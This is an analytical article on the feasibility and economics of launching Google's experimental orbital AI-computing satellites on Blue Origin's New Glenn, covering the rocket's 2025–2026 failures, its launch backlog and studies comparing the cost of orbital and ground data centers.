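The table builds a light and a heavy version of the illustrative 100 kW satellite. **It is an illustration and not a description of Google's design.**

| Part | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 1.0 ton (345 m² at 3 kg/m²) | 2.6 tons (430 m² at 6 kg/m²) |
| Radiator | 1.0 ton | 5.0 tons |
| Cold plates, pumps and packaging | 0.3 tons | 2.0 tons |
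| Rack and radiation shielding | 0.7 tons | 1.6 tons |
| Battery | 0.1 tons | 0.4 tons |
| Structure, thrusters, lasers and radios (25% extra) | 0.8 tons | 2.9 tons |
| **Total** | **3.9 tons** | **14.5 tons** |

The light radiator follows Turyshev's design study, and the heavy one is like the Space Station's but runs hotter. The light version also leaves out most of the server cabinet and switches the chips off during eclipses.

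The frame that holds and releases the satellites might take up a tenth of the rocket's capacity. That leaves these numbers:

| Capacity to Google's orbit | Light satellites | Heavy satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tons | 6 | 1 |
| 20 tons | 4 | 1 |

Blue Origin said the rocket will carry several satellites, which rules out the heavy version of the satellite. Three would fit within 30 tons only if each weighed no more than 9 tons. With the light radiator, the heavy satellite would still weigh 9.5 tons, so Google needs to save weight in more than one part or run a rack that uses less than 100 kW.

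Volume is less of a problem. The fairing holds very roughly 450 cubic meters, perhaps half of it usable after allowing for gaps and the curved walls. If each layer of the folded array were 2 cm thick and the radiator 5 cm, a light satellite would take up about 20 cubic meters, and 11 would fit. With layers about twice as thick and a bulkier body, a satellite would take up about 50 cubic meters, and four would fit. In both cases the rocket would reach its weight limit first.

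### Three flights

| Date | Payload | Result for the payload | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Blue Origin's own test equipment | reached orbit | lost |
| 13 November 2025 | two NASA probes bound for Mars | correct path | landed |
| 19 April 2026 | BlueBird 7, a communications satellite | wrong orbit | landed again |

New Glenn's first flight was a test, and the equipment on board was meant to stay attached to the second stage. Fortune reported that the flight reached orbit after 13 minutes, but the booster missed its landing on the ship. *We May Finally Know Why New Glenn Exploded on the Launch Pad* (Phelan, 2026) calls the second flight one of the rocket's more successful missions.

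On the third flight, Blue Origin reused a booster for the first time and recovered it again. The second stage fired as planned for about 10 minutes and was due to fire again about 69 minutes after liftoff, according to Aviation Week. The stage then failed to produce enough thrust to reach the intended orbit. AST SpaceMobile expected insurance to cover the loss of its BlueBird 7 satellite.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches, found that a leak of extremely cold propellant had frozen a hydraulic line. SpaceNews' *Blue Origin completes investigation into New Glenn launch failure* reports that Blue Origin identified nine corrective actions and that the FAA allowed launches to resume.

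This failure matters more to Google than the lost booster on the first flight. To reach 650 km with a heavy load, a second stage normally enters a lower orbit, coasts to that orbit's high point and fires again. Google's satellites would therefore depend on the same kind of restart. If the second burn fell short, they might have to use up their own fuel to reach a sun-synchronous orbit.

### The explosion of 28 May 2026

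Days after the FAA's decision, Blue Origin placed the next New Glenn on the pad for a hot-fire test, in which the engines run while clamps hold the rocket down. The rocket exploded, but Bezos confirmed in a post quoted by Scientific American that nobody was hurt.

Limp (2026), in *New Glenn Return to Flight*, listed the damage. Dave Limp is Blue Origin's chief executive. Besides the rocket, the company lost:

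- the tower that protects the pad from lightning;
- the transporter-erector, a machine that carried the assembled rocket to the pad and tilted it upright;
- the hydraulic cylinders.

Accounts differ on whether the rocket was carrying satellites. Central Florida Public Media's *Engine valve to blame for Blue Origin rocket explosion* (2026) states that the explosion destroyed the payload. Limp's list does not settle this because it covers only equipment at the pad.

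The tanks for oxygen, hydrogen and natural gas were the most valuable equipment left intact, because replacements take a long time to make. The water tower and the assembly building were also in good condition. The building contained three second stages and the booster that had flown twice.

The main access tower was in worse condition than Blue Origin first suggested. On 1 June Limp expected to repair it in place, and at the end of the month he described it as in good shape. But he had also posted a video of a crane that would take the damaged tower apart, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026). By November Blue Origin had repaired and restacked the tower, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026).

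Investigators traced the explosion to the main oxygen valve of one BE-4 engine and confirmed this by inspecting the wreckage. In the August entry of Blue Origin's *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026), Limp announced small changes to the valve that engineers could also make to existing engines. He expected the new parts by the end of that month, and the team was still checking other possible causes.

A small change helps the schedule, since a redesigned engine could have taken years to test. But the April and May failures had unrelated causes in different stages, and fixing both does not rule out further faults in a rocket that has flown so little.

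### A different way to prepare the rocket

To save time, Blue Origin decided not to build another transporter-erector. It adopted a procedure it had already been developing for a larger version of New Glenn:

1. Workers join the two stages horizontally in the assembly building.
2. A transporter takes the rocket to the pad.
3. A crane turns the rocket upright and lowers it onto the launch table.
4. Workers bring the satellites to the pad inside the fairing, and the crane lifts them onto the rocket.
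5. The crane moves away before launch.

Limp expects this procedure to allow more frequent launches. It could also protect customers' satellites, since the crew could test the engines before lifting the satellites into place. However, crane work at this height requires fairly calm weather, and nobody has yet prepared a New Glenn for launch this way.

### The return to flight

Limp promised on 1 June that New Glenn would fly again by the end of 2026. In October Bezos still expected a flight in December. In early November, Limp told employees in a memo that the date had moved to January 2027, partly because summer weather had slowed the rebuilding.

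*蓝色起源新格伦火箭因发射台重建延误复飞推迟至2027年1月* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting, puts New Glenn's return to flight in January 2027, only about 10 days later than the earlier internal target. That would be less than nine months after the explosion. By comparison, SpaceX took 15 months to launch again from the Cape Canaveral pad where a Falcon 9 exploded in September 2016, although it could use other pads in the meantime and had less reason to hurry.

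Blue Origin has also moved some of its testing elsewhere. An agreement announced in July lets the company test second stages at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi (Low, 2026, *NASA to Support Blue Origin New Glenn Rocket Testing, Advance Artemis*). Blue Origin used to run these tests on its launchpad and wants to keep them from interfering with launches (Foust, *Blue Origin To Test New Glenn Upper Stages At Stennis*).

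On 4 December 2026 Blue Origin announced that a second stage had passed its first hot-fire test there. The same day, *1 004 secondes de feu* (Lausson, 2026) reported that a BE-3U engine had run continuously on the ground for 1,004 seconds, a record for the engine and more than one and a half times as long as the first burn in April. This is encouraging evidence of endurance, but a single long run does not reproduce the April fault, which involved a frozen line and prevented a normal second burn.

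New Glenn was still grounded at that point. The harder test will be firing a complete rocket on the rebuilt pad with the new valves, since Blue Origin's last such firing destroyed its rocket.

### The customers already waiting

Google is joining a long queue. Besides the orders from Amazon and EnduroSat, the main commitments are:

- AST SpaceMobile wants New Glenn to carry more of its large BlueBird satellites.
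- NASA needs the rocket for its return to the Moon.
- The US Space Force has selected Blue Origin for about seven national-security missions.

The Moon missions alone could take up much of the schedule. The first is a test of the Blue Moon Mark 1 cargo lander, which Blue Origin hopes to launch in early 2027. New Glenn is also due to carry NASA's VIPER rover and two lunar vehicles from other companies, according to Spaceflight Now. A larger lander, meant for astronauts, has to refuel in space, so each of its missions may need several New Glenn launches.

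New Glenn has at least 25 other flights planned: 12 for Amazon under firm orders, seven for the Space Force, four carrying cargo to the Moon and two for EnduroSat. This count excludes flights for AST SpaceMobile, the crewed Moon missions and Blue Origin's own satellite networks. Some of the 25 could fly after Google's mission, so the count is only a rough measure of demand.

The number of flights Blue Origin can complete before this mission depends on its launch rate. The table assumes that New Glenn resumes flying in January 2027 and launches at a steady pace until the end of March 2029.

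| Flights per year | Total by the end of March 2029 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (average for 2025 and 2026) | 3 |
| 6 | 13 |
| 12 | 27 |
| 16 | 36 |

If Blue Origin flies New Glenn once a month, it could launch nearly all of the queued missions by early 2029. At six flights a year, it would have to move Google ahead of customers who ordered earlier to meet that date. At the rate of the past two years, Google would be unlikely to get a launch by then.

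Some customers may move their missions to other rockets. 凤凰网 reports that Amazon has turned to other launch companies while New Glenn is grounded. NASA has considered putting the first Moon lander on a different rocket, though administrator Jared Isaacman said in June that New Glenn remained the first choice. Each mission that moves makes room for another but gives Blue Origin one fewer chance to prove the rocket.

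NASA and Space Force missions can also delay commercial launches. If another accident left Blue Origin with only a few rockets, the Moon landing and military satellites would probably come first, and an experimental AI mission would be easy to postpone.

### More factories and more pads

Blue Origin is spending heavily to fly more often. Slashdot's *Blue Origin Announces $330M Upgrades to Rocket Facilities* (2026) quotes CNBC's report that the company will add two launch and landing pads for New Glenn, aiming to support several flights a week by the end of the decade. Space Florida's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces $600M Blue Origin Manufacturing Expansion, 500 High-Wage Jobs* describes a larger factory.

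The goal of several flights a week is not a sensible basis for planning. SpaceX first flew Falcon 9 in 2010 and did not average more than one launch a week until 2022. Blue Origin's new building for preparing satellites would handle at most 16 missions a year, according to WFTV's *Blue Origin breaks ground on new payload processing facility at Cape Canaveral* (2026), and other companies that launch military satellites will share it.

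Google's flight requires only a small part of this expansion, since about 12 flights a year would be enough. Blue Origin may already have much of the hardware, because its factory kept building and storing New Glenn stages after the explosion. A shortage of rockets therefore need not delay the first flights of 2027. Having only one crane and one pad to prepare the rockets may limit those flights more.

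A second pad would help most if another accident occurred. According to Blue Origin's *Returning Launch Complex 36 to Two Pads*, the company has started building one next to the existing pad for the larger 9x4 version of the rocket, which has nine engines on the first stage and four on the second. The current version is the 7x2. Limp wants the two pads to become fully interchangeable, so that either version could keep flying if an accident closed one pad.

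The 9x4 should carry 70 tons to low Earth orbit in a fairing 8.7 meters wide. If reaching Google's orbit reduced its capacity by the same share as the 7x2's, it could take about 47 tons there, enough for ten of the light satellites or two of the heavy ones. Neither company has said that Google will use the 9x4, and the rocket's first flights would bring new risks.

Blue Origin is also changing the engines. In November 2026 it announced Northstar, a booster engine with 715,000 pounds of thrust, compared with about 550,000 for the BE-4. More thrust could raise the rocket's capacity, but successful flights with the BE-4 would be weaker evidence that a rocket with a different engine is reliable. An unchanged 7x2 with a dozen successful flights would probably be Google's safest choice.

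### What other heavy rockets managed in four years

Google's launch window opens almost exactly four years after New Glenn's first flight. The table shows how four other large rockets did in the four years after their own first flights. The last column counts satellites in the wrong orbit as failures.

| Rocket | First flight | Flights in four years | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | June 1996 | 5 | 2 |
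| Delta IV Heavy | December 2004 | 2 | 1 |
| Long March 5 | November 2016 | 5 | 1 |
| Falcon Heavy | February 2018 | 3 | 0 |
| New Glenn, in its first two years | January 2025 | 3 | 1 |

None of the four flew more than five times. Falcon 9, a smaller rocket when it entered service, flew nine times in its first four years. If Google's mission were New Glenn's fifteenth flight, New Glenn would be well ahead of all of them.

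Low demand explains part of this, since few customers needed a rocket as powerful as Delta IV Heavy or Falcon Heavy. New Glenn, however, has more orders than it can fly. Long March 5 is the more worrying example because it failed on its second flight in 2017 and China did not launch it again for almost two and a half years. A similar gap after the next New Glenn failure would push Google's mission into 2030 or later.

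All four failures happened on a rocket's first or second flight, and the seven later flights within the four years succeeded. However, seven flights are weak evidence, and Ariane 5 failed again in 2001 and 2002.

Vulcan, from United Launch Alliance (ULA), is New Glenn's closest relative because two BE-4 engines power its first stage. It first flew in January 2024. In August 2026, ULA was keeping it grounded because of a problem with one of its solid-fuel boosters, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion*. SatNews' *ULA Clears Blue Origin BE-4 Engines, Focuses Vulcan Failure Probe* (2026) reports that by November ULA had cleared the engines and was investigating trouble with the fuel supply in Vulcan's main stage. That removes one possible worry about the BE-4, but it also means that a rocket from a company far more experienced than Blue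 Origin was still having serious problems in its third year.

### What would have to go right

For Google to launch on time, Blue Origin would have to:

- resume flights in the first half of 2027 and put the first few payloads into the correct orbits;
- work up to roughly one launch a month by 2028;
- avoid another accident that stops flights for more than a few months;
- carry loads of 20 tons or more, and prove the route to a near-polar orbit.

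Google would also have to deliver several satellites of a new type by about the end of 2028, so that workers could fuel them and attach them to the rocket.

None of these five steps is unrealistic, but a serious problem with any of them could delay the launch. If each had an independent 80% chance of going well, the chance of all five going well would be 33%. These percentages are guesses, and the steps are not fully independent because an accident would affect several at once. Still, a launch in late 2029 or 2030 seems more likely than one in the first quarter of 2029.

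A delay of a few months would do little harm to a research project, especially if the satellites were late too. A long delay would be harder to work around, because if Google designs its satellites to fill New Glenn's 7-meter fairing, they may not fit inside the 5-meter fairings of Falcon Heavy, Vulcan or Ariane 6. Google could make the satellites narrower when folded so that they fit other rockets, but it would have to decide on this early in the design.

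## Does the launch make economic sense?

The flight is probably worth its price as an experiment, since the launch might cost Google $70 million to $200 million, less than 1% of the cost of building a gigawatt data center. But it is far too expensive as a way to get computing power. For the illustrative 100 kW satellite, the launch alone would cost roughly six to ten times as much as expensive electricity on the ground.

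Computing in orbit could become competitive in the 2030s if launch prices fall by about 90% and satellites rarely fail. One 2026 study finds a small saving over a ground data center, but another from the same year projects that computing in orbit would still cost about 1.5 times as much after a decade of improvement.

### What might the flight cost?

Google and Blue Origin have not disclosed the contract's value. Wikipedia's *New Glenn* article gives a price of $68 million to $110 million per launch. With a full load of 45 tons to low Earth orbit, that would be about $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram.

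Amazon's payments suggest that the price could be higher. GeekWire reports that Amazon paid Blue Origin an estimated $1.8 billion under its launch agreements in one fiscal year and $578 million the year before. The total of $2.4 billion comes to about $200 million per launch if divided among Amazon's 12 firm orders, or $88 million if divided among all 27 firm and optional launches. Amazon may have paid for preparations that benefit every later flight, but it may also still owe money, since New Glenn has not yet launched any of Amazon's satellites.

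Google pays for the whole flight, so a lighter load raises the price per kilogram. The mission's orbit limits the load to perhaps 20 or 30 tons, and any unused capacity raises the price per kilogram further. The last row of the table shows four satellites of 3.9 tons each, the light version of the illustrative design.

| Load | Launch at $68 million | Launch at $110 million | Launch at $200 million |
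|---|---|---|---|
| 45 tons, low Earth orbit | $1,500/kg | $2,400/kg | $4,400/kg |
| 30 tons, Google's orbit | $2,300/kg | $3,700/kg | $6,700/kg |
| 20 tons, Google's orbit | $3,400/kg | $5,500/kg | $10,000/kg |
| 15.6 tons, Google's orbit | $4,400/kg | $7,100/kg | $12,800/kg |

These prices are ordinary for 2026. *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), a commentator's analysis of launch prices, divides SpaceX's list prices by each rocket's maximum load and gets about $3,170 per kilogram for Falcon 9 and $1,520 for Falcon Heavy. Customers on SpaceX's shared flights to sun-synchronous orbit pay $350,000 for the first 50 kg and $7,000 for each additional kilogram. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), puts launch costs at several thousand euros per kilogram.

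### Where the $200 threshold comes from

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that launch could stop being prohibitively expensive at $200 per kilogram, a price they think it could reach by the mid-2030s. They base the date on a learning curve, in which the price falls by a fixed percentage each time the total mass launched doubles. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% per doubling.

The calculation starts with Falcon Heavy's introduction, when SpaceX had launched about 400 tons in total and the price was about $1,800 per kilogram. As a formula:

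price per kg = $1,800 × (M / 400)^log₂(0.8)

M is the total mass that SpaceX has launched, in tons, and the exponent is about −0.322. The study estimates that reaching $200 would take another 370,000 tons, which the formula confirms:

- (370,000 + 400) / 400 = 926, or almost ten doublings.
- 926 to the power −0.322 is 0.111.
- $1,800 × 0.111 = $200.

Launching that mass would take about 1,800 flights of SpaceX's reusable Starship rocket at 200 tons each, or about 180 a year for ten years. If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tons, the price would fall to about $300.

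The result depends heavily on the learning rate. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that other starting points give rates of 18% to 24%. With the same initial price and mass, reaching $200 would require about 860,000 tons at 18% but only about 100,000 tons at 24%.

A study in the journal PNAS Nexus, cited in *The $200/kg Threshold*, independently supports a rate near 20%. It covered 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025 and found that costs fell by an average of 21.2% per doubling. But costs hardly fell between the 1970s and about 2000, then dropped sharply when SpaceX introduced Falcon.

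### Have prices followed the curve?

SpaceX's prices have not fallen as far as the curve predicts since Falcon Heavy's introduction. More than 10,000 Starlink satellites are now in orbit (van Berkel, 2026, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*). Even if each weighed only 260 kg, like the early ones, they would have raised the total mass SpaceX has launched from 400 to at least 3,000 tons. At that mass, the formula gives $940 per kilogram, but Falcon Heavy's list price is still about $1,520.

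The forecast may still be partly right, for two reasons. SpaceX's costs may have fallen more than its prices, since estimates of its profit margin run as high as 75%. Prices also tend to drop when a new rocket enters service, so the next large drop may not come until Starship does.

Starship is making progress but is not yet a working cargo rocket. By 4 September 2026 it had made 13 test flights, and on the twelfth it released 20 dummy satellites and two modified Starlinks, according to *The $200/kg Threshold*. SpaceX had not yet recovered and reused both stages or begun routine commercial deliveries.

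SpaceX plans for Starship version 3 to carry only 100 tons when reused, and is targeting 200 tons for version 4. At 100 tons per flight, the learning curve would require about 370 launches a year. Forethought notes that current US approvals allow 145 launches a year.

Both Agüera y Arcas and colleagues and Forethought also estimate directly what a Starship launch might cost SpaceX:

| Flights by each stage | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Forethought |
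|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $460/kg | about $475/kg |
| 10 | under $60/kg | about $93/kg |
| 100 | under $15/kg | about $19/kg |

At ten flights per rocket, the two cost estimates differ mostly because Google assumes a load of 200 tons and Forethought assumes 150. SpaceX would charge customers more than these costs. If three-quarters of the price were profit, a cost of $60 would become a price of $240, and a cost of $93 would become about $370. Ten flights per rocket would therefore meet Google's threshold only if SpaceX accepted a lower margin.

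New Glenn is unlikely to reach $200 per kilogram in its present form. A launch carrying 45 tons would have to cost $9 million, and one carrying 30 tons $6 million. That money would have to cover a new second stage with two engines, refurbishment of the booster and the launch itself. Forethought reports that Blue Origin investigated a reusable second stage from 2021 to 2025 and then shelved it.

### From dollars per kilogram to dollars per kilowatt

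To compare a launch price with an electricity bill, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues spread the cost of the launch over the satellite's power and lifetime:

cost per kW per year = (mass × launch price per kg) / (power × lifetime)

The study's main example is a Starlink V2 Mini, which weighs 575 kg, has an estimated 28 kW of solar power and lasts five years. Launching it at $200 per kilogram would cost $115,000. The satellite supplies 140 kilowatt-years of energy over its life, so the launch cost is about $820 per kilowatt-year. The study gives $810 because it uses a less rounded power figure.

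Satellites that produce less power per kilogram cost much more per kilowatt. At the same launch price, an early Starlink satellite costs $1,470 per kilowatt per year, an Iridium satellite $6,900 and a OneWeb satellite $7,500. Their owners designed them for communications and had little reason to maximize power per kilogram.

The study estimates that electricity for a ground data center in the United States costs $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year. This range is based on prices of 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour and includes the extra power for cooling and other equipment.

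The next table applies the formula to New Glenn and to the light version of the 100 kW satellite, which weighs 39 kg per kilowatt.

| Launch price | Starlink V2 Mini, per kW per year | Illustrative satellite, per kW per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200/kg | $810 | $1,560 |
| $1,500–2,400/kg (New Glenn, 45 tons) | $6,100–9,700 | $11,700–18,700 |
| $2,300–3,700/kg (New Glenn, 30 tons to Google's orbit) | $9,300–15,000 | $17,900–28,900 |
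| Electricity on the ground | $570–3,000 | $570–3,000 |

Launching the illustrative satellite to Google's orbit on New Glenn would cost at least six times as much as the most expensive electricity in the study and more than 30 times as much as the cheapest.

Even at $200 per kilogram, how the launch bill compares with the electricity bill depends on the satellite and the competing site. Launching the illustrative satellite would cost as much as the highest electricity bill at $385 per kilogram, but the price would have to fall to $73 to match the lowest. Google's $200 threshold is a reasonable round number for the price at which the two bills become similar, though nothing changes abruptly at that price.

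The Starlink example also overstates the case for orbit because it counts all the power from new solar panels. A computing satellite would lose some of that power as the panels aged, and its pumps, radios and thrusters would use some of the rest. It would also need a heavier radiator. The Starlink satellite weighs about 20 kg per kilowatt, compared with Turyshev's figure of 34 to 59 kg for a computing satellite.

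### What the comparison leaves out

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done a full economic analysis. They compare the cost of launching the satellites with the cost of electricity on the ground. They exclude the cost of the satellites, the ground buildings and the chips on both sides.

Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost. Van Berkel estimates that a gigawatt site costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of energy a year. Five years of free electricity would save $3 billion, or 5% to 9% of the construction cost. An orbital operator would also avoid paying for a building and a grid connection, but would have to buy solar arrays, radiators and spacecraft.

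The reference design in *The $200/kg Threshold* weighs 41 kg per kilowatt, so at $200 per kilogram the launch costs $8.3 million per megawatt. Everything around the computers costs another $8 million per megawatt, which is the author's own estimate because nobody has built such a system. The total is $16.3 million per megawatt for perhaps five years of use.

An equivalent building on the ground costs $10 million to $14 million per megawatt, before chips. If it lasts 20 years, five years of use accounts for $2.5 million to $3.5 million of that. Energy, staff, maintenance and taxes add about $4.5 million by Van Berkel's estimate, for a total of $7 million to $8 million. An orbital data center would cost about twice as much, even at Google's threshold price.

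Both operators have to buy chips, so including them makes the cost gap smaller in percentage terms. At Forethought's figure of $25.6 million per megawatt, orbit would cost about a quarter more overall. This calculation ignores interest and failures.

According to Turyshev, a satellite of 40 kg per kilowatt must cost less than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch if it is to compete with ground infrastructure. Launching on New Glenn to Google's orbit would alone cost more than twice the top of that range. Building the satellite cheaply enough would also be hard, since a large conventional communications satellite can cost tens of thousands of dollars per kilogram.

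Age makes the satellites more expensive to use. Chips on the ground become outdated just as quickly, but their owner can replace them and keep the building, the power lines and the cooling. In orbit, the solar array and radiator normally have to be replaced along with the chips. Turyshev expresses the effect as a factor that multiplies the cost of each useful year:

factor = kT / (1 − e^(−kT))

T is the planned life in years and k is the share of value lost each year. If 10% of the satellites fail each year, the factor over five years is 1.27. If chips on the ground also improve by 20% a year, k rises to 0.3 and the factor to 1.93. The 1.93 figure somewhat overstates orbit's disadvantage, because a ground operator's old chips lose value too.

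The next omission is repairs. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center would lose 9% of its computing capacity each year, a rate based on Meta's experience on the ground, and so 38% after five years. It therefore adds 38% to the cost of launch and all hardware except chips. This is fairly cautious if only individual chips fail, because the average loss over the five years is about 20%.

The remaining costs are insurance and ground links. Turyshev includes insurance among the costs but gives no price. If a launch had a 10% chance of failing, a fair premium would be at least 10% of the insured value, or $30 million if the satellites and launch were together worth $300 million. Google could afford to bear that risk itself instead of buying insurance.

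Turyshev estimates that a ground station for laser links costs roughly $5 million to $50 million. Five of the most expensive would cost $250 million. That is $250 per kilowatt for a gigawatt in orbit, but more than $400,000 per kilowatt for six 100 kW satellites. Google can avoid this expense in 2029 by using radio.

### Why do the cost studies disagree?

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, came to a fairly favorable conclusion in May 2026. It compared the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years, including $25.6 billion of chips in every case:

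| Data center | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar power and gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, own solar power and large batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion |

The orbital designs also become lighter as the launch price falls, so the lower price explains only part of the improvement. Forethought expects orbital data centers to become competitive within three to five years if Starship's development stays on track, but does not expect them to supply a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030.

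The consultancy BCG is more skeptical and estimates that computing in orbit now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground. In its realistic case for the next five to ten years, launch prices fall by 67% and satellite weight by half, but computing in orbit costs 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. In its most optimistic case, with full use of Starship and a failure rate of 5%, it costs 1.1 times as much.

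The table compares Forethought's middle case with BCG's realistic one. The masses and launch bills follow from other figures in the studies.

| | Forethought | BCG |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price today | about $1,500/kg | about $1,500/kg |
| Future launch price | $100/kg | about $500/kg |
| Future satellite mass per kW | about 40 kg | about 10 kg |
| Launch bill for a gigawatt | about $4 billion | about $5 billion |
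| Period of the comparison | 5 years | 20 years |
| Failures | 9% of computing capacity a year | failure rate of 10% to 30%, and a fault may end a whole satellite's use |
| Spending on chips | same as on the ground | today, more than the total cost of a ground data center |
| Cost compared with the ground | 0.93 times | 1.5 to 1.8 times |

Launch costs explain little of the disagreement. BCG assumes a launch price five times as high but also much lighter satellites, so launching a gigawatt costs almost the same in both studies.

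**The larger difference is in chip spending.** BCG puts the 20-year cost in orbit at $660 million to $750 million per megawatt today, and says processors account for about half. That is $330 million to $375 million for processors alone, compared with $230 million to $300 million for everything in a ground data center. Even if launches were free, orbit would cost about twice as much. The orbital operator in BCG's estimate evidently has to buy many more chips, or more expensive ones, and the most likely reason is losses from failed satellites.

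Forethought's approach is correct if chips fail one at a time, because a ground operator would also have to replace them. But it underestimates the loss if a broken pump or power converter disables a whole satellite whose chips still work.

As launches get cheaper, chips make up a larger share of the cost of losing a satellite. At Forethought's prices, the chips in a 100 kW satellite cost about $2.6 million. If New Glenn carried six such satellites for $110 million, launching each would cost about $18 million, seven times the value of its chips. At $100 per kilogram, launching a 4-ton satellite would cost only $400,000, so its chips would account for most of the cost of losing it.

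Orbital data centers therefore need a low launch price to come close to the cost of ground data centers, and whether they can beat that cost depends on the failure rate. In BCG's realistic case, cutting the failure rate from 30% to 10% lowers the cost of orbit from 1.8 to 1.5 times that of the ground.

Van Berkel accepts a launch bill of only $2 billion for a gigawatt, based on Elon Musk's target of 10 kg per kilowatt and a price of $200 per kilogram. At 40 kg per kilowatt, the bill would be $8 billion. He is still skeptical, mainly because laser links between neighboring satellites carry much less data across a large cluster than the cables in a data center do. He concludes that answering users' requests in orbit may be feasible but that training the largest models there is unlikely to be competitive.

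### Would anyone pay more for orbit?

An operator might accept a higher price to avoid waiting for electricity. In Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, the average wait for a grid connection is seven to ten years, according to International Energy Agency figures in *The $200/kg Threshold*.

This problem does not justify a large premium for orbit, because a company can also build its own power supply on the ground. In Forethought's comparison, solar power with gas backup costs slightly less than a grid connection, and solar power with large batteries costs 13% more. An operator with enough land would have little reason to pay 50% more for a satellite.

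BCG expects orbital data centers to win 10% to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040 despite their cost. Some of the uses it lists, such as processing satellite images before sending them down, have a clear reason to be in orbit. Governments might also pay to keep sensitive data off foreign networks.

By far the largest category in BCG's market forecast is work that can wait, such as translating documents in bulk. This work can be done in orbit because delays don't matter much, but that gives customers no reason to pay more for it. The forecast therefore seems too optimistic unless the price of computing in orbit falls nearly to the price on the ground.

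### Is the flight worth its price as an experiment?

The flight is a poor purchase if judged by the computing it delivers. At van Berkel's construction costs, $110 million would pay for about 2 to 3 megawatts of capacity on the ground, enough for 18 to 31 racks of 100 kW each, including the chips and building. The same money would launch perhaps four to six racks into orbit, and Google would still have to buy the satellites.

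An experiment can be worth more than its output if it improves a larger decision. Suppose the mission costs $500 million, a guess that includes several satellites of a new design. In Forethought's middle case, an orbital data center saves $2.6 billion per gigawatt over five years compared with a grid-connected site. If Google eventually built 10 gigawatts in orbit, it would save $26 billion. The mission would pay for itself if it raised the chance of that outcome by 2 percentage points, without discounting for the delay before the savings arrived.

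Google would learn a lot from the flight about how often its chips fail in orbit. Four to six satellites with 64 TPUs each would carry 256 to 384 chips. If 9% failed each year, Google would see about 23 to 35 failures in the first year, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about a fifth. Its engineers would also learn what a rack-sized satellite weighs and costs to build.

Google would learn much less from the launch about how often whole satellites fail, which probably matters more to the cost. The chance of all six satellites surviving the first year would be 74% if the annual failure rate were 5%, and 53% if it were 10%. Seeing all six survive would therefore hardly help Google tell those two rates apart, though it would be strong evidence against a rate of 30%, at which the chance is only 12%.

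Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue for starting early because large space projects take so long to develop. That is a good argument for a modest program. One unnecessary flight would cost Google little, whereas starting in 2035 would leave it several years behind if launch prices had fallen by then. The case for waiting is that even perfect satellites will be too expensive for ordinary computing if Starship never becomes cheap, and Google will know much more about Starship by 2029. The argument for starting early would therefore not justify ordering hundreds of satellites before launch prices fall.

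## Why would Google hire a company planning its own orbital data centers?

Google has few rockets of this size to choose from, and Blue Origin and SpaceX, the two American companies best placed to sell it one, both plan to compete with it. Reuters does not say why Google chose Blue Origin, but the most plausible inference is that Google wants a second supplier besides SpaceX.

Blue Origin is also a weaker rival than SpaceX for now. Its project, Sunrise, has no approval and no finished satellite design, while SpaceX has a license for up to a million computing satellites.

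### Project Sunrise

Blue Origin's *Application* (2026), dated 19 March, asks the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to 51,600 satellites. They would fly in sun-synchronous orbits at altitudes of 500 to 1,800 km, with 300 to 1,000 satellites in each orbital plane, so the full constellation would have between 52 and 172 planes.

If the satellites in each orbital plane of Blue Origin's Sunrise were evenly spaced, neighbors would be roughly 40 to 170 km apart, compared with 100 to 200 meters in Google's example formation. Google's calculations suggest that a laser link could still carry about 10 terabits per second over Sunrise's longer distances, so Blue Origin may have picked the easier layout.

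The satellites would exchange data by laser and use radio mainly for control signals. They would send most of their data to the ground through TeraWave, a communications network that Blue Origin announced in January 2026 and wants to start launching in the fourth quarter of 2027. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* (2026) gives TeraWave's planned size as 5,280 satellites in low Earth orbit and 128 in medium Earth orbit, which is higher up.

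TeraWave is intended for businesses, governments and data centers. IEEE ComSoc's *Blue Origin announces TeraWave* compares TeraWave's top speed of 6 terabits per second with 1 gigabit per second for the best user terminal on Amazon's satellite network, now called Leo.

The main text of the application leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge Sunrise, including the power and mass of a satellite, the cost and the launch dates. Blue Origin acknowledges that it is still designing the satellite and will have to revise its debris plan.

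Blue Origin's claims about cost are also hard to reconcile with its founder's. The company told the FCC that orbital data centers fundamentally lower the marginal cost of computing and that New Glenn would make new, lower prices possible. But Bezos gave a much slower timetable in October 2025, when he said he expected computing in space to become cheaper than data centers on the ground within "the next couple of decades", according to GeekWire.

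The application lists New Glenn's capacity as 70 metric tons, the figure for the planned 9x4 version. If each Sunrise satellite weighed 3.9 tons, like the light version of the illustrative 100 kW satellite, the constellation would weigh about 200,000 tons and take about 2,900 launches, even at 70 tons each. According to the FAA's *Blue Origin New Glenn* page, the current launch license allows up to 12 flights a year from Cape Canaveral.

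### The deadlines Blue Origin wants to avoid

Under the FCC's usual rules, a company must launch half of its satellites within six years of approval and the rest within nine. It must also post a bond that rises from $1 million to $5 million, and it loses the bond if it misses the deadlines. Blue Origin has asked the FCC to waive both requirements.

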